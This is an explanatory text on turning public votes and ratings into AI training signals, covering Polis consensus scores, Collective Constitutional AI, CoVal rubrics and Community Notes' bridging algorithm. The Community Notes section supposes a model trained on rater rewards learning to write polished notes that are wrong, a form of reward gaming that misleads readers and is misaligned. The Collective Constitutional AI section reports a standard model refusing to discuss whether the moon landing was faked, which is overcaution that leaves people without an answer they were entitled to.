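Group-aware consensus scores a statement by how well it does in every group. For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a member agrees:

p = (1 + number in the group who agree) / (2 + number in the group who vote).

The score is the product of these estimates, p₁ × p₂ × … × p_G, where G is the number of groups. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. Small and colleagues intend the score to protect against the tyranny of the majority, because a large group's size does not offset a small group's opposition.

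In the five-reviewer example, two of the three people in group 1 agree that the reply should ask about other medicines, and neither of the two in group 2 does. The raw shares are 2/3 and 0, and their product is 0. Polis's formula adds 1 to each group's count of agreements and 2 to its count of votes, so the estimates are 3/5 and 1/4, and the score is 0.15. These additions stop one or two early votes from pushing an estimate to 0 or 1. Before anyone votes, both estimates are 1/2 and the score is 0.25, so the five votes have lowered it.

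Majority vote also rejects this statement, by 3 to 2. If C changed sides, the majority label would become "agree", but group-aware consensus would rise only to 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.20, because group 2 would still be unanimously opposed. The score is not suitable for a panel this small. Small and colleagues put the minimum at dozens of people and tens of statements.

### Voting without replies

Small and colleagues describe Polis as a way of scaling up deliberation, but participants cannot reply to each other. The designers left out replies because threads let individuals drag a conversation off topic. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of how opinions change, describes the well-structured discussion that theorists of deliberative democracy have in mind, in which participants exchange reasons, justify their positions and encounter diverse perspectives. Polis offers diverse perspectives, and participants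 can give a reason within the 140-character limit, but nobody can question or answer it.

Most participants do not stay long. In Gelauff's data, the median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes, and only about one in twelve demonstrably returned for a second. Participants who vote on the first day and never return do not see any statements submitted later.

Polis can be part of a deliberation, as it was in Taiwan, where face-to-face meetings followed the online vote. On its own it is closer to a wiki survey, a term Small and colleagues also use for it, in which respondents supply the questions as well as the answers. The lack of replies is useful for labelling because people who cannot argue with each other give more independent judgements, as Condorcet's argument for majorities requires. The independence is not complete, because organisers can choose to show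 participants the opinion map as they vote. In 2021 Small and colleagues knew of no study of how seeing the map affects participants' behaviour.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used Polis to write a constitution for a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe this was the first language model trained on principles that the public supplied collectively.

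Collective Constitutional AI recruited 1,002 US adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and geography, to vote on rules for a chatbot and propose their own. Voting began with 21 seed statements. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 passed moderation, and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The published average of 34 per person seems to be the number of votes per submitted statement. Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups.

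The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. The scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. To match the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, they went down the list until they had 95 ideas from the public, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They then turned the statements into training instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

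A score of 0.723 requires more than 72 per cent support overall. If both groups agree equally, each must reach about 85 per cent, because 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. Higher agreement in one group can offset lower agreement in the other to some extent, so 99 per cent in one and 73 per cent in the other would give about the same score. Very small panels could not reach it. If all five reviewers in the running example had agreed, the formula would have given 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.60.

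The agreement needed to reach the cut-off also depends on how many groups Polis finds. The same 85 per cent agreement in each of four groups gives 0.85⁴ = 0.52, well below the cut-off, and a statement would need about 92 per cent in each group to pass. This makes scores from different conversations hard to compare, and Gelauff's recalculations suggest that even within one conversation the number of groups can depend on the method used. An easy remedy is to take the square root of the score when there are two groups and the fourth root when there are four, so that 85 per cent agreement in every group scores 0.85 in both cases.

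Sampling error also matters, because a second sample of the same size would probably have produced a noticeably different list of rules. If the votes had been spread evenly across the 275 surviving statements, each would have received at most about 139, roughly 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. This split uses the group sizes before the researchers removed invalid participants, which were 708 and 386. With 85 per cent agreement in both groups, the 95 per cent interval for a statement's score is about 0.62 to 0.83, and the median statement's 0.70 is well inside it.

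### Training on the public's rules

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public constitution and the other Anthropic's standard one. In this kind of training, a grader model compares two possible replies and selects the one that better fits a given principle. Its selections then serve as the training signal, as human preferences do in RLHF.

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
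|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores come from people's choices between pairs of replies. The 22-point gap in harmlessness means people would prefer the standard model about 53 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant, but Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), an earlier blog post about the same experiment, reports no significant difference. Huang and colleagues' table labels the measure "harmfulness", although their text says "harmlessness" and treats a higher score as better.

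The clearest difference was in social bias. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it has too little information to answer. The public model was less biased in all nine of its categories, and the improvement was especially large for disability. The researchers suggest this may be because the public constitution has a principle about accessibility for people with disabilities and the standard one does not. However, they compared only one trained model of each kind, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training with the same constitution.

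The experiment is good evidence that a developer can train a model on rules from the public without making it less capable. It is much weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because none of the tests directly measured whether either model followed its constitution. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, which limited how much the models could differ. Anthropic also used the same training prompts for both models, and says this was probably a mistake because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts. In one suggestive example, the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked. The public model explained the evidence that it was real, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on objectivity, while the standard model refused to answer.

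### What the organisers decided

The public supplied the statements and the votes, but the organisers made many decisions about who took part and what happened to the results. Anthropic is unusually frank about these decisions in its post.

Participants had to say that they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screen, people were confused and submitted irrelevant statements. Huang and colleagues thought the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screen required much more than having heard of ChatGPT, and even that requirement would have excluded 42 per cent of Americans. The result therefore represents people interested in AI better than it represents Americans in general.

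Moderation removed about three quarters of the submitted statements. In the conversations Gelauff studied, the median rejection rate was 30 per cent where participants faced a growing supply of statements and 14 per cent where they could finish the list. Many of Anthropic's removals were duplicates or gibberish, but others involved judgement. The organisers rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model could not report anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but the statement would be relevant to a model that can send emails.

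Huang and colleagues doubt that the seed statements made a material difference, since few of the final 275 statements were seeds. But they used seeds because people in the pilots wrote much less useful statements without examples, which is hard to reconcile with that doubt.

The organisers also merged similar statements so that an idea would not count several times just because several people had submitted it. For example, they combined three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination into one principle, whose wording nobody had voted on. Merging also discards evidence of how many people cared about an issue, and Anthropic says it is unsure whether it made the right trade-off.

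The consensus rule affects the content of the constitution more than any other choice. One statement was that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty before collective welfare. The rule excluded both because the opinion groups disagreed about them. A consensus rule gives developers guidance only where people already agree, but users will also ask about questions that divide people. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model.

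*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI alignment with legal reasoning, describes the public model's performance as encouraging for democratic participation, but notes that a single constitution governs the model in all cases, even when the user disagreed with some or all of it. Any vote that produces one result also applies to the people who voted against it. This is a reason to let users adjust a model's behaviour where that is safe, rather than return to rules that the company wrote alone.

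### Scoring by the least supportive group

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, use a simpler score. Max-min agreement is the lowest level of agreement in any group:

b = min(a₁, a₂, …, a_N),

where a₁ to a_N are the shares that agree in each of N groups. The name comes from choosing the statements for which this minimum is highest.

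| Agreement in each group | Group-aware consensus (without smoothing) | Max-min agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 85%, 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 85%, 85%, 85%, 85% | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| 96%, 70% | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 75%, 75% | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Max-min agreement does not fall when more groups with the same level of support are added, but it depends only on the least supportive group. The last two rows show that the rules can rank statements in opposite orders. The statement with 96 and 70 per cent support scores higher under group-aware consensus, while the one with 75 per cent in both groups scores higher under max-min.

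Konya and colleagues recognise that their score takes no account of group size and that one group can dominate it. They propose a more general formula, in which each group's agreement aⱼ has the weight

wⱼ = e^(α(b − aⱼ)) × sⱼ^β,

where sⱼ is the group's share of the population, and the score is the weighted average of the groups' agreement. With α = 0 and β = 1, it is simply the share of all voters who agree. As α increases, the least supportive group counts for more, until the score reaches the minimum. For the five reviewers, with β = 1, the score is 0.40 when α = 0, 0.29 when α = 1, and close to 0 when α is very large. The formula makes the choice between majority rule and a group veto explicit, but it cannot say which α is fair.

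Polis finds groups from the votes, whereas Konya and colleagues defined them by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. Community Notes, which adds context to posts on X, places people on a continuous scale instead. Demographic groups stay the same from one question to the next, and anyone can check the calculation. But they may miss the division that matters, as they probably would have in Taiwan, where the dispute was between supporters and opponents of Uber. Adding more demographic groups also tends to lower the minimum by chance, because small groups have noisy results. For their final votes, Konya and colleagues kept at least 100 people in every group.

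They used the score to help write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. They repeated the same process for each topic, including three collective dialogues, which are online sessions on a commercial discussion platform called Remesh. In the first dialogue, 250 to 300 Americans learned about the issue, answered open questions and voted on one another's answers. Each person could vote on only a fraction of the answers, so a model estimated the missing votes. GPT-4 turned the answers with the highest max-min agreement into draft clauses, experts revised them, and a second group commented on them in the second dialogue. In the third, about 1,000 new participants voted on the result.

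Overall support was 75 per cent for the medical guidelines, 78 per cent for those on vaccines and 81 per cent for those on wars. In the least supportive demographic group, it was 70, 72 and 75 per cent respectively. This final vote is an advantage over Collective Constitutional AI, whose participants never voted on the finished principles. But not every clause is suited to a public vote. The medical guidelines include a ranking of sources by trustworthiness, which doctors had suggested and 64 per cent of the public supported. Whether the ranking is sound is a matter of professional judgement, so the lower support is little evidence against it.

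OpenAI funded this work through its Democratic Inputs programme, which gave ten teams $100,000 each. In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) note that nearly all the projects were variations on Polis. They partly blame the call for proposals, which required at least 500 participants and gave a Polis-like system as an example. They also question whether public participation has to produce abstract principles, and whether those principles need consensus. One of the ten teams, at the University of Washington, tried collections of cases instead of principles. Cases are attractive for labelling because almost everyone can vote for a principle like "be respectful" and still disagree about which of two replies is respectful.

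### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

In 2025 OpenAI surveyed people in 19 countries about cases and compared the results with its Model Spec. The participants did not read the Spec. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts for which people could reasonably want different responses from a model, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their choices.

OpenAI had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time, a figure that is not corrected for chance. OpenAI also warns that the model had been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from that training. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

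OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that made the ranker agree more closely with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, the researcher could not have read the responses of a much larger crowd.

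OpenAI then decided which proposals to adopt. Its reviewers considered risks that participants had no reason to think about when judging one reply at a time, such as mass political manipulation. This is a fair reason not to follow the votes automatically. But because OpenAI made the decision, participants were providing evidence of public opinion, in Coyne's terms, and had no authority over the result. OpenAI did not show them the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their views in them. The Spec has since changed considerably. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised it around five values, so the 80 per cent figure applies only to the older version.

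### CoVal: votes on what a good reply needs

Rankings record which reply people prefer but not why. In the same study, OpenAI also asked participants to rate criteria for a good reply, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned these ratings into a public dataset of rubrics.

For each prompt, participants rated six criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant the reply should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant it should avoid doing so, and the size of the rating showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write their own criteria, which only they rated. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

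The full version, CoVal-full, keeps all of these criteria, including ones that conflict. Each has the weight

weight = mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4).

A reply's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total. Meeting a criterion with a negative weight lowers the score.

Ratings can reverse a majority vote. Suppose the five reviewers rate "The reply should ask what other medicines the user takes" at 8, 6, −2, −3 and −4. Three of the five are against it, as before, but the mean is +1 because the two supporters feel more strongly. Multiplying the mean by the fourth root of 5 gives a weight of about 1.5, so a reply now scores higher for asking the question.

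The fourth root gives extra weight to criteria that more people rated, but not much. Sixteen raters double a criterion's weight, and it takes 81 to triple it. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated at 10 has a weight of 10, exactly the same as a criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average. This keeps unusual concerns alive, but it also gives a lot of influence to anyone who writes a criterion and gives it top marks. (Later sections return to unequal voting power.)

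The shorter version, CoVal-core, is easier to use. Language models, with human review, reword the criteria to be positive, merge overlapping ones, and select up to four that are highly rated and do not conflict with each other. A reply's score is the share of these criteria it meets.

To test both versions, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new. For 140 of the prompts, participants ranked three replies: the crowd's earlier favourite, a rewrite of it that followed some of the criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. When two replies had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings for each prompt, the scores matched the averaged order for about 75 per cent of pairs.

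The second figure is higher for the same reason that averaged ratings are more reliable than individual ones. CoVal predicts a crowd's preferences better than a particular person's. On the original study's four replies, which varied more, the full version matched the crowd's order on 61 per cent of pairs and the core version on 58 per cent. The researchers caution that the two sets of replies are too different for a direct comparison, but the lower figures are a reason not to treat 75 per cent as typical.

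One objection to CoVal-core is that choosing the highest-rated criteria favours dominant views. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants asked for relevant Islamic context, and others asked the model to avoid religious commentary unless the user wanted it. CoVal-core omits both requests but keeps one for simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues accept that CoVal-core often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives among their participants. They reply that they published the full version alongside it so that anyone can see what they removed and try other weights, and that the scores are for diagnosing models, not for measuring objective quality.

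This answer works for researchers who go back to the full version, but not for a developer who trains on the core version alone. In the test, the two versions ranked about 90 per cent of pairs in the same order, which suggests that pruning made little difference. But the test measured success by what most participants preferred, and all three replies were versions of the crowd's favourite, so a criterion that mattered only to a minority could disappear without affecting the result. To detect that, a developer would need to report results separately for different groups of participants, as Hitzig and colleagues recommend when opinion is split.

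## Scoring by agreement between opposed groups

Community Notes adds corrections and missing context to misleading posts on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes, other volunteers rate them, and X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Scoring items by this kind of support is called bridging, and Community Notes is the largest working example. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 213 million ratings of 2.3 million notes by 1.1 million people. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a similar feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

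Community Notes started in January 2021 as Birdwatch, and the pilot showed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* that this method was open to partisan rating, because reviewers favoured notes by people on their own side. Polis's group-aware consensus deals with a similar problem using opinion groups. Community Notes instead places every reviewer and note on a line and adjusts the ratings for their positions.

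### How the score works

Reviewers rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The model predicts each rating as

predicted rating = overall mean + reviewer's leniency + note's helpfulness + (reviewer's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The system estimates viewpoints from the ratings alone. It looks for the values that bring its predictions as close as possible to the actual ratings, so people who rate notes in the same way end up with similar viewpoints. In practice, the line corresponds closely to left and right in politics. If a reviewer and a note are on the same side of zero, the last term is positive and the model predicts a better rating. The note's helpfulness is the part of its ratings that the other terms do not explain.

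Suppose the overall mean is 0.25 and eight reviewers rate each of two notes. Each reviewer has a leniency of 0 and a viewpoint of +1 or −1.

| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers at +1 | Six say helpful | Two say helpful, two somewhat helpful |
| Reviewers at −1 | Two say not helpful | Two say helpful, two somewhat helpful |
| Mean rating | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.50 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.25 | 0.50 |

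The notes have the same mean rating, but the model scores Note 2 as twice as helpful. For Note 1, it predicts 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.50 = 1 for one side and 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.50 = 0 for the other, which match the ratings exactly. For Note 2, it predicts 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 for everyone, which is the average rating on each side. Note 1 had a high mean only because six of its eight reviewers came from the side that liked it.

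### When X publishes a note

X publishes a note only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). The note must also pass other checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over not-helpful ratings. A note that scores below −0.05 gets the status "not helpful", according to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Notes in between stay at "needs more ratings". A note's status can change for two weeks, and then X locks it. X also runs variants of the model for particular topics and groups of users, but Andreou and Sirivianos report that every variant puts viewpoints on a single line.

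Note 2 appears to qualify, but eight ratings are not enough. The fitting procedure penalises large values, which has the same effect on helpfulness as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. For a note with k ratings, Laprevotte gives

helpfulness = average residual × k / (k + 8.97),

where the residual is what remains of a rating after subtracting the overall mean, the reviewer's leniency and the effect of viewpoint. Note 2 therefore scores only 0.5 × 8/16.97 = 0.24. It would need 36 ratings in the same proportions to reach 0.40.

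The penalty stops X from publishing notes because of a few lucky or friendly ratings. As a side effect, a mildly favourable rating can lower a note's score. Suppose Note 2 has just reached 0.400 with 36 ratings, and a neutral reviewer then rates it somewhat helpful. This rating is 0.25 higher than the overall mean, but it lowers the score to 0.397 because a note needs an average residual of at least 0.40.

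The five reviewers' votes in the earlier example would produce no label under this method, although majority vote gave "disagree". If we treat their statement about other medicines as a note, with group 1 at +1, group 2 at −1 and the same overall mean of 0.25, the average rating is 2/3 in group 1 and 0 in group 2. The midpoint of these averages is 1/3. Subtracting the overall mean gives a helpfulness of about 0.08 before the penalty, which is too low to publish the note and too high to reject it.

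### Reviewers' own records

In 2022 Twitter introduced a score called Rating Impact. New contributors start at zero and can write notes only once they reach five. Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) give the same threshold. A contributor's score rises when their rating of a note matches the note's eventual status and falls when it does not. Alimohammadi and colleagues report that writers lose the right to submit notes if at least three of their five most recent notes end up rated "not helpful".

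X scores notes in two rounds, and the second leaves out reviewers whose own scores are too low. Reviewers need at least ten ratings and a score of at least 0.66 to be included, according to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, an undated page of documentation. The score is the share of a reviewer's ratings that matched the note's final status, with a heavy penalty for approving abusive notes. It includes only ratings made before the note had a status, so reviewers cannot raise their scores by copying a known result. Andreou and Sirivianos list this kind of filter as part of the 2026 system, although the cut-offs may have changed.

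The filter gives each reviewer a weight of 0 or 1. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that once the model has accounted for viewpoint, every reviewer who passes the filter has equal influence on a note's helpfulness score, regardless of how well they judge notes.

### From ratings to training data

X publishes the ratings, giving AI developers an unusually large public source of human judgements. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed training on these ratings with reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), a version of RLHF. The reward model would predict how reviewers with various viewpoints would rate a draft note. The system would then calculate the note's helpfulness from these predicted ratings and use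 it as the reward, so a draft that pleased only one side would receive a low reward.

Li and colleagues recognise that this would reward notes for seeming helpful, whether or not they were accurate. A model could learn to write polished, well-sourced notes that were wrong. It could also settle on a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest rewarding novelty as well. They want people to keep deciding which notes X shows, whether a person or a model wrote them.

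RLCF was only a proposal in 2025, and it is unclear whether anyone has since trained a language model with this reward. Researchers have trained smaller components. Laprevotte describes a system that combines existing notes into "supernotes" and scores them with a model trained to predict helpfulness. X has released an open-source note writer with model-training code. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes supporting models meant to save reviewers' time. This work differs from using community ratings to train the language model that writes the notes.

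### AI-written notes in the field

X has let outside developers connect AI note writers since mid-2025. Reviewers see that an AI wrote the note and rate it under the same rules as any other. The *AI Community Notes tracker* from Indicator, a publication about digital deception, lists a report that eight bots now write half of X's Community Notes. When the tracker launched, AI wrote about 23 per cent of helpful notes. Outside developers may have less opportunity than these figures suggest. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X itself runs the six dominant AI writers.

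In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI writer on the live platform between November 2025 and January 2026. The AI writer searched the web and X for evidence, then wrote 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings.

X published 13.1 per cent of the AI notes and 18.0 per cent of the human ones, but this comparison may understate how well the AI did. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later. The median AI note had 22 ratings and the median human note had 51, and the penalty described above lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

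Li and Bakker therefore looked at individual ratings and found that politically neutral reviewers rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones on the scale from 0 to 1. They also recalculated helpfulness using only reviewers who had rated every note on a post. The average was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human ones. In this smaller sample, 2.4 per cent of AI notes and 1.9 per cent of human notes qualified for publication, but the difference was not statistically significant.

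Li and Bakker describe the AI's advantage as extending across the political spectrum, but it was again about 0.10 among left-leaning reviewers and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The AI notes were more popular overall, but most of the improvement came from the centre and the left, whereas a bridging system is designed to find notes that appeal to both sides.

Collaborative Notes, which X launched in February 2026, let reviewers contribute more directly to the writing. When an experienced note writer flags a post, X's language model Grok drafts a note. Reviewers rate it and suggest changes, and the system may then produce a new version. Revising a note this way is different from training the model on the feedback.

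De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 versions produced by early May. The system was most likely to adopt factual corrections and additional context, and rarely adopted opinions about whether a post needed a note. Notes generally became more helpful as people contributed, especially when someone challenged the draft's main claim. But Collaborative Notes reached "helpful" status less often than notes written by people or AI alone.

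De and colleagues identify a shortage of reviewers as a main cause. They counted 211,850 ratings and suggestions, or about 11 per version. By Laprevotte's formula, a note with 11 ratings needs an average residual of 0.73 to be published. A neutral reviewer of average leniency who finds a note fully helpful contributes only 0.75, given the overall mean of 0.25 used above, so nearly every reviewer would have to give the note the top rating. But most Collaborative Notes were on posts with no other notes, so even a low success rate may be better than nothing.

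### Does support from both sides indicate quality?

Published notes seem mostly accurate. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and other research where small, politically balanced crowds matched professional fact-checkers. This is to be expected, because people who usually disagree are less likely to share a bias, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement among people who think alike.

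Opposed groups can still share a mistake, as the five nurses with the outdated handbook did, and the model would count it as helpfulness. The crowd is also not entirely independent of experts. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a finding that one in twenty notes refers explicitly to professional fact-checking sources.

A note's failure to win support from both sides is much weaker evidence that it is bad. An accurate note that one side dislikes can get the same ratings as a slanted one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) make this objection in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, after analysing 1.9 million notes. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report that X never showed 74 per cent of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026)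 reported that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, examined false claims about the 2026 midterms and found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1 per cent of them. Some of those claims may have gone unflagged because nobody wrote a suitable note, which is not a fault of the scoring rule.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures for the programme's first four years, when X published 8.3 per cent of notes, after an average delay of 26 hours, and 87.7 per cent stayed at "needs more ratings" without getting a verdict. That status is misleading because it covers two kinds of note. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that some have too few ratings, while X has blocked others because their early ratings were sharply polarised.

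Laprevotte estimates that, of 529,847 unpublished notes that passed every check except the helpfulness threshold, about a third would eventually pass that too if they kept receiving ratings like the ones they already had. Many will never get those ratings, since 44 per cent of those at least 180 days old had received no further ratings from established reviewers after the first day.

The delay matters more to readers than to AI developers, because a training label is just as useful two days late. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite evidence that a note reduces reposts by about 50 per cent if it appears within 12 hours, but by less than 10 per cent after about 48 hours. The missing verdicts are a bigger problem for developers. If they used published notes as good examples and all other notes as bad ones, the model would learn to avoid many accurate notes that were controversial or that few people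 saw. Training on the individual ratings and treating notes with few ratings as uncertain would be safer.

### Errors in a simulation

Nobody knows how helpful real notes truly are, so Truong and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated ones. In an easy test, 2,000 reviewers each rated all 2,000 notes. The algorithm withheld 1.3 per cent of the helpful notes, and 7.0 per cent of the notes it published were unhelpful.

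They then simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 reviewers, with an average of about 92 ratings per note. Even with honest reviewers, the algorithm consistently withheld more than 40 per cent of helpful notes. This rose to over 80 per cent when some reviewers were much more lenient than others. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80 per cent of the published ones were unhelpful.

When about 12 per cent of reviewers consistently acted in bad faith, both error rates rose to 100 per cent, meaning that the algorithm published no helpful notes and every note it published was unhelpful. Truong and colleagues also found that a coordinated minority of 5 to 20 per cent could keep particular helpful notes from appearing.

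The simulation counted a note as helpful only if its true values met the publication thresholds, so a published note could be "unhelpful" because its true helpfulness was slightly below 0.40 or because its viewpoint was too strong. An error rate of 80 per cent therefore does not mean that 80 per cent of published notes were false. The real system also has more safeguards than the basic model. Social Media Today reports that X detects unusually correlated ratings and stops them from helping a note reach "helpful" status. The simulation is therefore better evidence about what makes errors more common than about how common they are on X.

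### Pressure to agree with the result

X judges reviewers by whether they agreed with the final status, which gives them a reason to predict the result instead of giving their own opinion. Ignoring ratings made after the result is known does not remove this incentive. Alimohammadi and colleagues model it as

reported rating = ρ × own opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected result,

where ρ is between 0 and 1. If a reviewer thinks a note deserves 1, expects a result of 0.2 and has a ρ of 0.75, they will report 0.8. Alimohammadi and colleagues show that even if the Community Notes model is otherwise correct, this kind of conformity makes its estimates of helpfulness systematically wrong.

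They looked for it in practice by comparing ratings before and after October 2022, shortly after Rating Impact came in. The share of reviewers on the minority side of the line fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent. Among the 1,202 people who were active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well their viewpoints matched the notes' fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Reviewers on the minority side also shifted away from controversial notes. The share of their ratings that went to these notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the change among other reviewers.

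This pattern is consistent with conformity, but there are other explanations. A weaker link between viewpoint and ratings could mean that reviewers had become less partisan, which is what X would want. The programme also relaxed its definition of a helpful note at around the same time, and Elon Musk bought Twitter that October. The arrival of new users cannot explain the whole change, because early users' viewpoints moved more than later users' did. Still, Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons of controversial and uncontroversial topics do not identify the cause. The rules clearly create an incentive to conform, but it is unclear how large an effect this has.

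### More than one kind of disagreement

Community Notes can bridge only the divisions that its model represents. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model with two dimensions instead of one. The first separated left from right, and the second seemed to reflect trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding the second dimension improved predictions of ratings not used to fit the model, but adding a third helped little.

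They then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically. X had published 71.5 per cent of those that were also neutral on the second line, but only 11.7 per cent of those furthest from neutral on it. A model with one line records the notes furthest from neutral as having weak appeal, and doesn't record that people at one end of the second line found them helpful.

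These notes also have low helpfulness scores in the two-line model, and Andreou and Sirivianos accept that some may simply be less helpful, so it does not follow that X should publish more of them. A note that people who distrust institutions reject has not bridged the divide over institutional trust. The stronger criticism is that the current model gives no special credit for agreement between people who have the same politics but very different levels of trust.

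Goyal and colleagues are sceptical about adding lines because the typical reviewer has rated under 1 per cent of notes, so extra lines may capture noise, and because a single line explains over 83 per cent of the variation in votes in the US Congress. But members of Congress vote under party pressure that reviewers do not face, and the improved predictions on unseen ratings are direct evidence that the second line captures more than noise. According to X's documentation, as Andreou and Sirivianos describe it, X uses one line to avoid overfitting but expects to add more as the data grow.

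### Proposed repairs

Goyal and colleagues propose giving more influence to reviewers who are better at recognising quality. They replace the note's helpfulness in the formula with

reviewer's sensitivity to quality × note's helpfulness.

A reviewer has high sensitivity if their ratings follow the notes' estimated helpfulness after the model removes the effects of leniency and viewpoint. Someone who rates purely by political side, or at random, has a sensitivity near zero and hardly affects the score. On popular notes from the six months before the 2024 US election, this method needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy. It also made scores more stable when the researchers added simulated coordinated ratings to the real data.

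Alimohammadi and colleagues prefer to weight reviewers by consistency. Their method fits the usual model, measures how far each reviewer's ratings typically fall from its predictions, and gives more weight to reviewers whose ratings are closer to them. A reviewer who consistently disagrees with the majority can therefore keep their influence. The method's average error in predicting the following week's ratings was 5.7 per cent lower than the usual model's.

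These two proposals conflict. Goyal and colleagues object that a partisan can be highly predictable while ignoring quality, so rewarding consistency may reward partisanship. But their own measure of sensitivity depends on estimates of helpfulness that come from everyone's ratings. If X used it to decide who could write notes, reviewers would again have a reason to guess what others would say. The tests do not settle which proposal is better, because both teams measured success on real notes against other ratings rather than independent evidence that the notes were accurate.

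Laprevotte changes the publication rule but not the model's estimates of reviewers. The new rule publishes a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. It compares the support, the opposition, the number of ratings on each side and the number from reviewers far from the centre. The decision must also stay the same if one strongly negative rating is added.

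In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule published 75.4 per cent of the notes that X had published, plus 35,945 others. It published the shared notes a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X did. Laprevotte also examined ratings in X's data from raters the paper calls "population-sampled", who found the additional notes helpful about as often as those that only X had published. These ratings still come from Community Notes, so they are not independent evidence of accuracy, and a replay cannot show how reviewers would respond to a new rule.

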